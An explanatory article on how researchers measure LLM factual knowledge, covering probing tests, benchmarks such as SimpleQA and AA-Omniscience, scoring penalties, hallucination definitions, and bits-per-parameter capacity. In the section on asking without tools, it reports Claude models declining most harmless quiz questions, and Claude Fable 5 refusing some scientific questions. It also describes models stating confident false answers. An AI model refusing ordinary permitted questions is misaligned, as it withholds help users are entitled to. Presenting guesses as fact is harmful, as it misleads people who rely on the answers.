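# Measuring what large language models know: how factual knowledge scales and how it predicts hallucination

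## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it and repeats. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The computation runs through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, from about a hundred million in small models to more than a trillion in the largest. Anything the model can tell a user without looking it up must come from its parameters. Researchers want to measure which facts the parameters hold, partly because a model that lacks a fact will often state a false one instead.

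### How facts end up in the parameters

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model runs over a very large collection of text. At each position an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would have been more probable. A model of this kind gives a text of tokens w₁ to w_N the probability

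p(w) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it, and pretraining pushes that product up for the texts in the collection. Post-training follows. Here developers train the model further, for instance on example answers and on people's ratings of its responses, until it answers questions instead of merely continuing documents.

A language model acquires facts by learning to predict its training text, not by having them entered one by one. In that text, "Florence" tends to follow "Dante was born in", and grammar alone cannot predict it. The adjustments that make "Florence" more probable at that point amount to storing the fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work that traces much of this storage to the network's feed-forward layers, which behave like a lookup memory in which a pattern in the preceding text acts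 as the key and the layer's output favours the words that go with it.

A language model lacks facts that were removed from its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymised text, asking both for facts with no document to consult. On one set of questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% after training on ordinary text and 3.9% after training on anonymised text.

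### What counts as a fact

Most of this research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A direct question gives the subject and relation and asks for the object, as in "Where was Dante born?" A reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject, which works only when the object identifies a single subject. The Dante example can't be reversed because many other people were born in Florence.

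Li narrows the idea to facts that nobody could derive from other facts. For example, Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014, and a model has to guess that date if its parameters don't hold it. The product of 17 and 23 is excluded because a model can work it out if it has learned multiplication, which is a procedural skill.

### The work of 2019 and 2020

A conventional knowledge base stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, which people or extraction software must enter. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve the same purpose without fine-tuning. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence stating that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA, turned triples into sentences using one hand-written template per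 relation, then checked whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

The best model Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. It ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on 41 relations from the Wikidata database. A system built to extract facts from text scored 33.8%, but it was given the sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, but only 24.3% where subjects and objects can each have several matches. Petroni and colleagues considered such scores a lower bound, because a different template might have elicited a fact that theirs missed. They also warned that the model might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

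Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, moved from blanks to real questions. Question-answering systems of the time usually searched a text collection first, like a student in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues removed the books. They trained Google's T5 models further on pairs of questions and answers, then posed new questions with no text attached, and called the task closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, accuracy rose with every step in size:

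| T5 model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| 770 million | 35.9% | 28.5% |
| 3 billion | 43.4% | 30.4% |
| 11 billion | 50.1% | 32.6% |

Increasing the parameters fiftyfold raised accuracy by 21 points on quiz questions but by fewer than 7 on Natural Questions, which come from web searches. Extra pretraining on sentences with names and dates blanked out also raised the largest model's accuracy, to 60.5% on TriviaQA, with no added parameters. The automatic marking was harsh. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong, only 62% were plainly errors. The link between size and closed-book accuracy has held up, most recently in *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of the nanochat models, whose training text is open to inspection.

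### Competing tests of knowing

The easiest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to check a single answer, but a correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a wrong one may be due to the wording of the prompt. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

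A stricter test therefore requires the right answer under every rephrasing and in both directions. The second requirement has proved harder to meet. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When asked to name the child in each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Post-training to protect private individuals might explain some of these failures, but models without any post-training showed the same asymmetry. The failures don't reflect an inability to make the inference, since a model can easily reverse the statement when it appears in the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent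 models and found no significant effect of phrasing, but direction still mattered for nearly all of them.

Both tests give a yes or a no, but Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, objected that knowledge comes in degrees. For example, on a LAMA item about the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost identical probabilities, roughly one in six each, with Naples just behind. The correct answer is Florence, but the model ranked Rome first, so it scored zero, the same score it would have received for ranking an unrelated city first.

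A test based on probability keeps that information. Pezeshkpour's version measures how much the model's whole distribution over possible next words changes when the prompt supplies the fact. If "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama" hardly changes the prediction for "Barack Obama is married to", the model already held the fact. To check the method, he trained models on sentences with progressively more content removed, so he knew which facts they should hold better. For BERT, this measure identified the better-learned fact in a pair 74.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ranking.

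The last kind of test uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to predict from these numbers whether a proposed answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge in a way that makes this test comparable with output-based ones. Correct and incorrect answers to a question are each given a score, and knowledge is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from the probe. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, measured knowledge was higher with the probe than with any output-based score, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

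One of their questions shows how far the tests can part company. Which company produces the Volvo B58? It is a bus, and the answer is Volvo Buses (or simply Volvo), but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gekhman and colleagues scored two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs, with the model Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Top answer, with score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
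| Probability of producing the answer | BMW (0.761) | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of judging the answer true when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (0.980 each) | 5 of 8 |
| Activation probe | Volvo Buses (0.465) | 8 of 8 |

Someone who asked the question once would most likely get "BMW" and conclude that the model did not know the answer. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced "Volvo Buses" and rarely produced "Volvo". The probe ranked every pair correctly, but it gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

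Philosophers also require that a belief fit with the believer's other beliefs, which none of these tests checks. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. These answers are inconsistent, so Llama-3 does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition of knowledge. It does under a more practical definition, which requires only that the belief lead to mostly correct predictions. The 105 people they surveyed, mainly philosophers and computer scientists, disagreed about whether current models know anything; 54% of the philosophers said no, compared with 31% of the computer scientists.

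Researchers can measure what a model knows without settling what it means for a model to know a fact, provided they state which test they used. For reliability, tests of the model's answers matter most, because users never see its activations. In this practical sense, parametric knowledge means the facts a model can produce from its trained parameters alone. A closed-book question is one the model must answer without search, tools or supplied text.

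### What a hallucination is

Roberts and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". A hallucination is a specific false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

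"Hallucination" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarisation, where it meant content that the source document did not support. In that tradition a true statement can be a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a supplied text that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is correct but contradicts the text. Researchers call this type intrinsic, and use extrinsic for statements that conflict with the training data or the outside world. Some researchers would use "hallucination" only for a mismatch with the evidence a model was supposed to use, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter of factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators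 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts that split. Closed-book questions come with no document to contradict, so their answers are judged against facts about the world.

Errors of reasoning need not come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The word was in the prompt, so knowing more facts would not fix the mistake. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident anyway, which they attribute to incentives. That exclusion is hard to apply because their formal definition requires only that the output contain a false claim. A confident wrong guess meets that definition, and Kalai and colleagues set out to explain such guesses.

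*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, uses a standard definition of lying, in which the speaker believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. It applies this definition by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. A model that has no birthday stored for someone and answers 15 June is inaccurate but not lying, whereas a model is lying if it reliably gives the right date when asked neutrally but a different one when it has something to gain. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly counts a falsehood as a lie only when the model has an incentive to mislead.

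### From storage to answer

Calderon and colleagues distinguish two failures that can both lead a model to answer a factual question wrongly. Their example is a question about which band made its live debut at a club called the Boardwalk, where the correct answer is Oasis. A model that names the wrong band may not have the fact stored in its parameters, which is a failure of encoding. Or it may have the fact stored, and be able to complete the sentence in a passage like the one it trained on, but be unable to recall the fact when asked an ordinary question, which is a failure of recall.

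Whichever it is, the model still has to respond, and it can either abstain with something like "I don't know" or give a name. Li and colleagues have asked successive models about Hackergame for years. In May 2024, GPT-4o could report that the contest existed, but it made up titles when they asked about its challenges. It had enough information to recognise the contest but not enough to answer the question, and it didn't abstain. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

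## How answers are turned into a knowledge score

A few questions about Hackergame show what a model knows about that topic, but to compare whole models, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a marking rule. Someone has to choose the facts, write questions that each have one answer, ask the model without giving it a search tool, grade thousands of replies and combine the grades into a number. These choices can affect which of two models ranks higher, so the order can depend on who does the scoring.

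### Choosing facts and writing questions

Nobody has a complete list of facts to sample from, so every benchmark depends on someone's judgment about which facts are worth asking about. Human writers chose the facts for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One writer wrote a question and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second writer then answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

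Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from what users want to know. Google's FACTS suite has four parts, of which FACTS Parametric is the closed-book one, with 2,104 questions. The team collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, picked the least common topics among them, and required a Wikipedia page to support every answer. Developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to store or recall the fact, not that it never saw it. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives a typical example: who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*? (Tommy Morgan.)

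*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is meant to test facts that people need at work. It covers 42 topics in six domains that together account for 44% of US wages: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running GPT-5 generated 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, and people reviewed the results. Most of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's phrasing could favour models from the same family.

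A question needs exactly one answer, and the answer must not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both Chicago and a law firm would be right, so SimpleQA's writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season. Artificial Analysis' agent similarly narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the question tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

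Benchmark builders also remove easy questions. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues discarded every question that any of five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered correctly. A score of 55% on FACTS Parametric therefore means that a model correctly answered 55% of the questions that none of the five answered correctly, not that it knows 55% of what people ask about.

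SimpleQA's questions reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. For example, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed 1,231 by allowing only one question per source page, 431 more as near-duplicates, and another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. Finally, they balanced topics and types of answer, removed questions with conflicting sources, and dropped the easiest of what remained.

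When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This may have lowered the scores of those models and related ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new set than on the old one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed.

### Asking without tools

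Haas and colleagues found that models answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly when search is on, so evaluators turn it off. They disagree on what to tell the model about guessing.

Artificial Analysis wants to see whether a model abstains when it should, so it tells the model to give just the answer and to say if it doesn't know, since that is better than answering wrongly. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SimpleQA Verified itself, wants to see how many facts a model can produce. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, every question now comes with the words "This is a guessing game, not a test" and a request for the model's single best guess.

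Epoch AI adopted its instruction on 27 August 2026, after testing nine wordings, and the question without an instruction, on 12 models. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low accuracy for Haiku under those conditions is a poor measure of what it knows. With the new instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested, and Epoch AI retired the older scores.

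### Grading the replies

A second language model grades the replies in all of these benchmarks by comparing each one with the answer key. SimpleQA's grader labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks a reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk incorrect, even if the model adds that it isn't sure about van Dijk. It marks "I don't know" or advice to look it up as not attempted.

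Artificial Analysis added a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Graders do well on easy cases. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader about two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark the same replies ten times with its randomness turned up, then read those whose marks varied most. Approximate numbers were one problem. The grader had rejected a reply of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, when the answer key gave 8,282. The team added an acceptable range to each numeric answer, in this case 8,199 to 8,365, and ruled that a reply listing several candidates counts as not attempted unless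 it gives one as its final answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every reply three times, and Cheng and colleagues average the grades. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 ranked the models in the same order, which reduces the concern that a Google model might be biased toward Google's models.

### From grades to a score

Suppose a model answers n questions, with c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. Four measures follow:

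- Accuracy = c / n
- Accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + i), where there is no partial grade
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 for a model that answers every question incorrectly to 100 for one that answers every question correctly. A model scores 0 if it gives as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

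Two invented models show how much these measures can differ. Out of 100 questions, Model X gets 60 right and 34 wrong, and abstains on 6. Model Y gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 64% (60 of 94) | 75% (45 of 60) |
| Hallucination rate | 85% (34 of 40) | 27% (15 of 55) |
| Omniscience Index | 26 | 30 |

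X knows more, but Y has the higher index because it gives 19 fewer wrong answers and only 15 fewer correct ones. X's hallucination rate of 85% means that when X lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 85% of the time instead of abstaining, not that 85% of all its answers are wrong.

Y's lead depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the index might deduct half a point for a false answer instead of a whole one, which would put X ahead by 43 to 37.5. The two tie at a penalty of 15/19, or about 0.79 points. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9 points, under which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct. X and Y would both score far below zero. The right penalty depends on how much harm a false answer does to someone who relies on it. The penalty also determines when a model gains by guessing.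 Researchers who estimate a model's size from its score disagree about whether to have a penalty at all.

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use another combined measure, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, or 2c / (n + c + i). X leads on this measure, 62% to 56%. A false answer lowers the F-score only slightly, so X would gain on average from any guess with more than about a 31% chance of being right, which is half its current F-score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing can still raise a model's F-score.

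Real models differ in the same way. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly. GPT-4o had higher accuracy and a higher F-score, but the Omniscience formula would have given it −23 and Claude −7.

The marking rules differ most over what a false answer costs compared with an abstention:

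| Benchmark | Questions | Main score | Extra cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Accuracy and F-score | None in accuracy; some in F-score |
| SimpleQA Verified (Google's scoring) | 1,000 | F-score | Some |
| SimpleQA Verified (Epoch AI's scoring) | 1,000 | Accuracy | None |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Accuracy | None |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | 6,000 | Omniscience Index | One point |

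Any single measure can mislead when read alone. A model that abstained every time would have a hallucination rate of 0%. It would also score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published their first results. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%.

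### Scores as of December 2026

AA-Omniscience has the most recent results. Artificial Analysis replaced version 1 with version 1.1 in October 2026.

| Date | Version | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
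| Early December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the April ones come from an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and are for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, which allows the most thinking (text a model generates before its final answer).

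Easier questions don't explain the rise, since models scored 2 points lower on average on version 1.1 than on version 1. For version 1.1, which it announced on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led that day with 48, so Fable 5.2 raised the best score by 19 points in under six weeks. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, and each model answers them once.

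Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had an index of 67, so about 12% of its answers were false, and it abstained or was partially correct on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57%, which means that even the most knowledgeable model on the leaderboard usually answers falsely when it doesn't give the right answer, though this applies to only 21% of questions.

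Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but their accuracy is probably lower as a result. Argon was in Artificial Analysis's October comparison, where no model had an index above 48, and with a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy can't be much above 50%. Fable 5.2 and Argon differ in the same way as X and Y, except that Fable's lead in knowledge is large enough to give it the higher index too.

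Google's own published figures are a year older. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on FACTS Parametric, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2% and GPT-5 at 55.8%. Google DeepMind also reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on FACTS Parametric. It abstained on 14% of the questions, which explains only part of the gap between it and the other models.

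Knowledge remains a weak point even for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions. Half of them test knowledge and half test reasoning. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

### Errors in the score

Faulty answer keys are the most direct source of error. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined the 56 answers that the grader marked wrong. The grader was wrong about 15 of these, and the third person had made a mistake on 13. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, for instance because they asked for a distance without saying whether it was by road or by air. Reputable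 sources disagreed on others, such as when Richard Nixon left the US Naval Reserve. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, but the car was shown there in two different years.

Haas and colleagues found many more problems. Of the 1,218 questions left after balancing, they removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. Both estimates may be right, because Haas and colleagues had already selected for questions that three leading models got wrong. That selection also picks up questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that knows the fact is marked wrong on them.

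The repairs changed scores even though the models stayed the same. Removing the conflicting questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and accepting approximate numbers raised it to 58.4%. Dropping 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6%.

Ambiguous names cause problems even when the answer key is right, as with the Volvo B58. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. One model replied that it could find no such player and asked for more details, and the grader could not determine whether this counted as an attempt.

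Answers can also go out of date, or be too recent for a model to have learned. SimpleQA includes only questions that people could answer by the end of 2023. Artificial Analysis prefers newer facts and accepts that this disadvantages models with older training text, though fewer than 2% of its original questions depended on information first published in 2025.

A leaked question is one whose answer a model may have learned from the benchmark itself. The model then knows that fact, but its correct answer no longer indicates how well it would do on other facts of the same difficulty. SimpleQA Verified is public, and Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct trained on it. Google keeps half of FACTS Parametric private, and Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of its original questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of its benchmark, it compared 86 models on the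 public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, which shows that the public sample is representative. If later models do better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be the likely reason.

Grading instructions can contradict themselves. Artificial Analysis originally prompted the grader to accept "100.2 million" when the correct answer was 100 million, but to mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the correct answer was 28. A partially correct answer doesn't raise or lower the score, so a model's score depends on which of these examples the grader follows.

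Some models decline questions for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions as a safety measure, and evaluators can have another Claude model answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when the evaluators counted refusals as failures. The December result for Fable 5.2 also used this kind of fallback, so it may not describe Fable alone.

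The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Hosts limit the length of replies, store parameters at lower precision to save money, and sometimes introduce bugs. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of open-weight models with copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored significantly worse. Those tests covered tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents, but a poor host could also lower scores on a closed-book test.

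Finally, there is luck in which questions a benchmark happens to contain. If a model would get a share q of all similar questions right, its accuracy on n of them has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n).

With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified has a margin of 2.8 points. Its score on FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 questions, has a margin of 1.8 points, the figure Cheng and colleagues give.

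The margin for the Omniscience Index is wider, because an answer can lose a point as well as gain one. In the formula, q(1 − q) is replaced by the share of right and wrong answers together minus the square of (index / 100), and the result is multiplied by 100. With 1,000 questions, X's index of 26 would have a margin of 5.8 points and Y's index of 30 a margin of 4.4, so Y's lead could easily be luck. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, since both get the same questions. Near-duplicate questions make a score less precise, because a model that is bad at Colombian municipalities would lose points on up to 119 SimpleQA questions for one gap in its knowledge.

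Running the test again does not remove this kind of error, which comes from the choice of questions. Repetition only averages out the randomness in a model's replies. On a test of long documents, Artificial Analysis reduced the average margin from 4.7 points to 2.6 by going from 10 runs to 25. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that scores hardly moved over ten runs, so the company chose to run that test only once.

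### What short questions miss

People often ask for explanations, summaries or biographies, and the replies can contain dozens of factual claims. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. To answer a short question, a model must supply one particular fact, but when writing at length it can leave out what it doesn't know or add details that nobody asked for. A longer answer also contains more claims that could be wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, it has only a 36% chance of containing no errors.

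The grading rules for short questions mostly ignore extra claims in a reply. SimpleQA Verified's grader, for example, assesses only the part that answers the question. Asked who governed Assam in early 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he stayed in office until 27 May 1950. The added date does not affect the grade, even if it is false.

Graders can check longer replies, but less reliably. Another part of the FACTS suite asks models about images, and its grader checks each reply against a human-written list of facts. One model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts on the list, but its reply failed because it also described the artist's black signature as white. On a standard measure of agreement with human raters, where 100 is perfect, this grader scored 72 for judging whether a reply covered the essential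 facts and 78 for spotting contradictions.

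## How many facts a model's parameters can hold

A benchmark score is the share of a chosen set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows in total. Researchers estimate that total in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and each extra bit doubles the number of options, so a fact with D equally likely answers takes log₂ D bits. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of a founding year that could be any of 500 years, which takes about 9 bits because 2⁹ is 512.

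A counting argument, set out in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), ties bits to parameters. If a computer stores each of W parameters in b bits, a model has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. With K questions and V possible answers to each, there are V^K possible answer keys, and a model that can learn any of them needs a different setting for each one. Therefore

bW ≥ K × log₂ V.

A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits of facts. How much of that space training really fills is a matter for experiment.

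### Counting with invented facts

Nobody knows how many facts ordinary training text contains or how many of them a model could guess. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of real company records. The models could sometimes give the longitude of a company they had never seen, because its name included a region's name.

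Random facts remove both problems. The researcher knows exactly how many possibilities there were, and a model can beat chance only by storing the answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented people and drew their details at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
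| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Each biography also gave the city where the person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined it. There were 160 million possible names, so learning which ones occurred in a set of 100,000 people took about 10.6 bits per person.

A program turned the details into sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". It had 50 templates for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences, so a model almost never trained on the same biography text twice.

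The measure gives credit for partial knowledge. If a model assigns probability q to the right answer out of D, it has learned log₂(D × q) bits. For a birth city, a model that gives the right one of the 200 a probability of 1/200 has learned nothing. At a probability of one half it has learned 6.64 bits, and at certainty the full 7.64. Allen-Zhu and Li added this up over all N people and divided by the number of parameters, P:

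R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the attributes. They leave out the rest of each sentence, because a model can predict words like "was born on" without knowing anything about the person.

### Two bits per parameter

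Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformer language models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter at every dataset size, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it.

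The shape of the network hardly mattered. Deep and shallow models did equally well, and so did models with no feed-forward layers, although earlier work had found that those layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. The attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, can evidently store facts too.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the models could use the facts they had stored. They trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The models could retrieve most of the stored facts, though those closest to their storage capacity lost some accuracy.

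Capacity depends heavily on repetition, and it fell to about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000. An exposure is one statement of the fact, in any wording, so a single pass over a large web crawl might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States. The model's architecture also made more difference with less repetition. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

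Real training text contains much that isn't worth storing. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, each of whom came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. The useful biographies still got 100 exposures each, but the models' capacity for them fell by as much as a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk text. Capacity didn't fall at all when the extra text kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people, so the loss came from the constant new detail rather than the volume of text. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" above each Wikipedia article, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

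All of these models were dense, meaning they used every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into separate "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Allen-Zhu and Li built versions with 32 experts per layer that used about 9% of their parameters at a time. Dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as these, or 1.5 times as much at 100 exposures. Capacity therefore depends mainly on a model's total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token.

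### Lower numerical precision

Developers often store parameters with fewer bits to save memory. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their finished 16-bit models to 8 bits, capacity didn't change, so each 8-bit parameter held a quarter of its theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggested that a good 4-bit model might need low precision during training as well.

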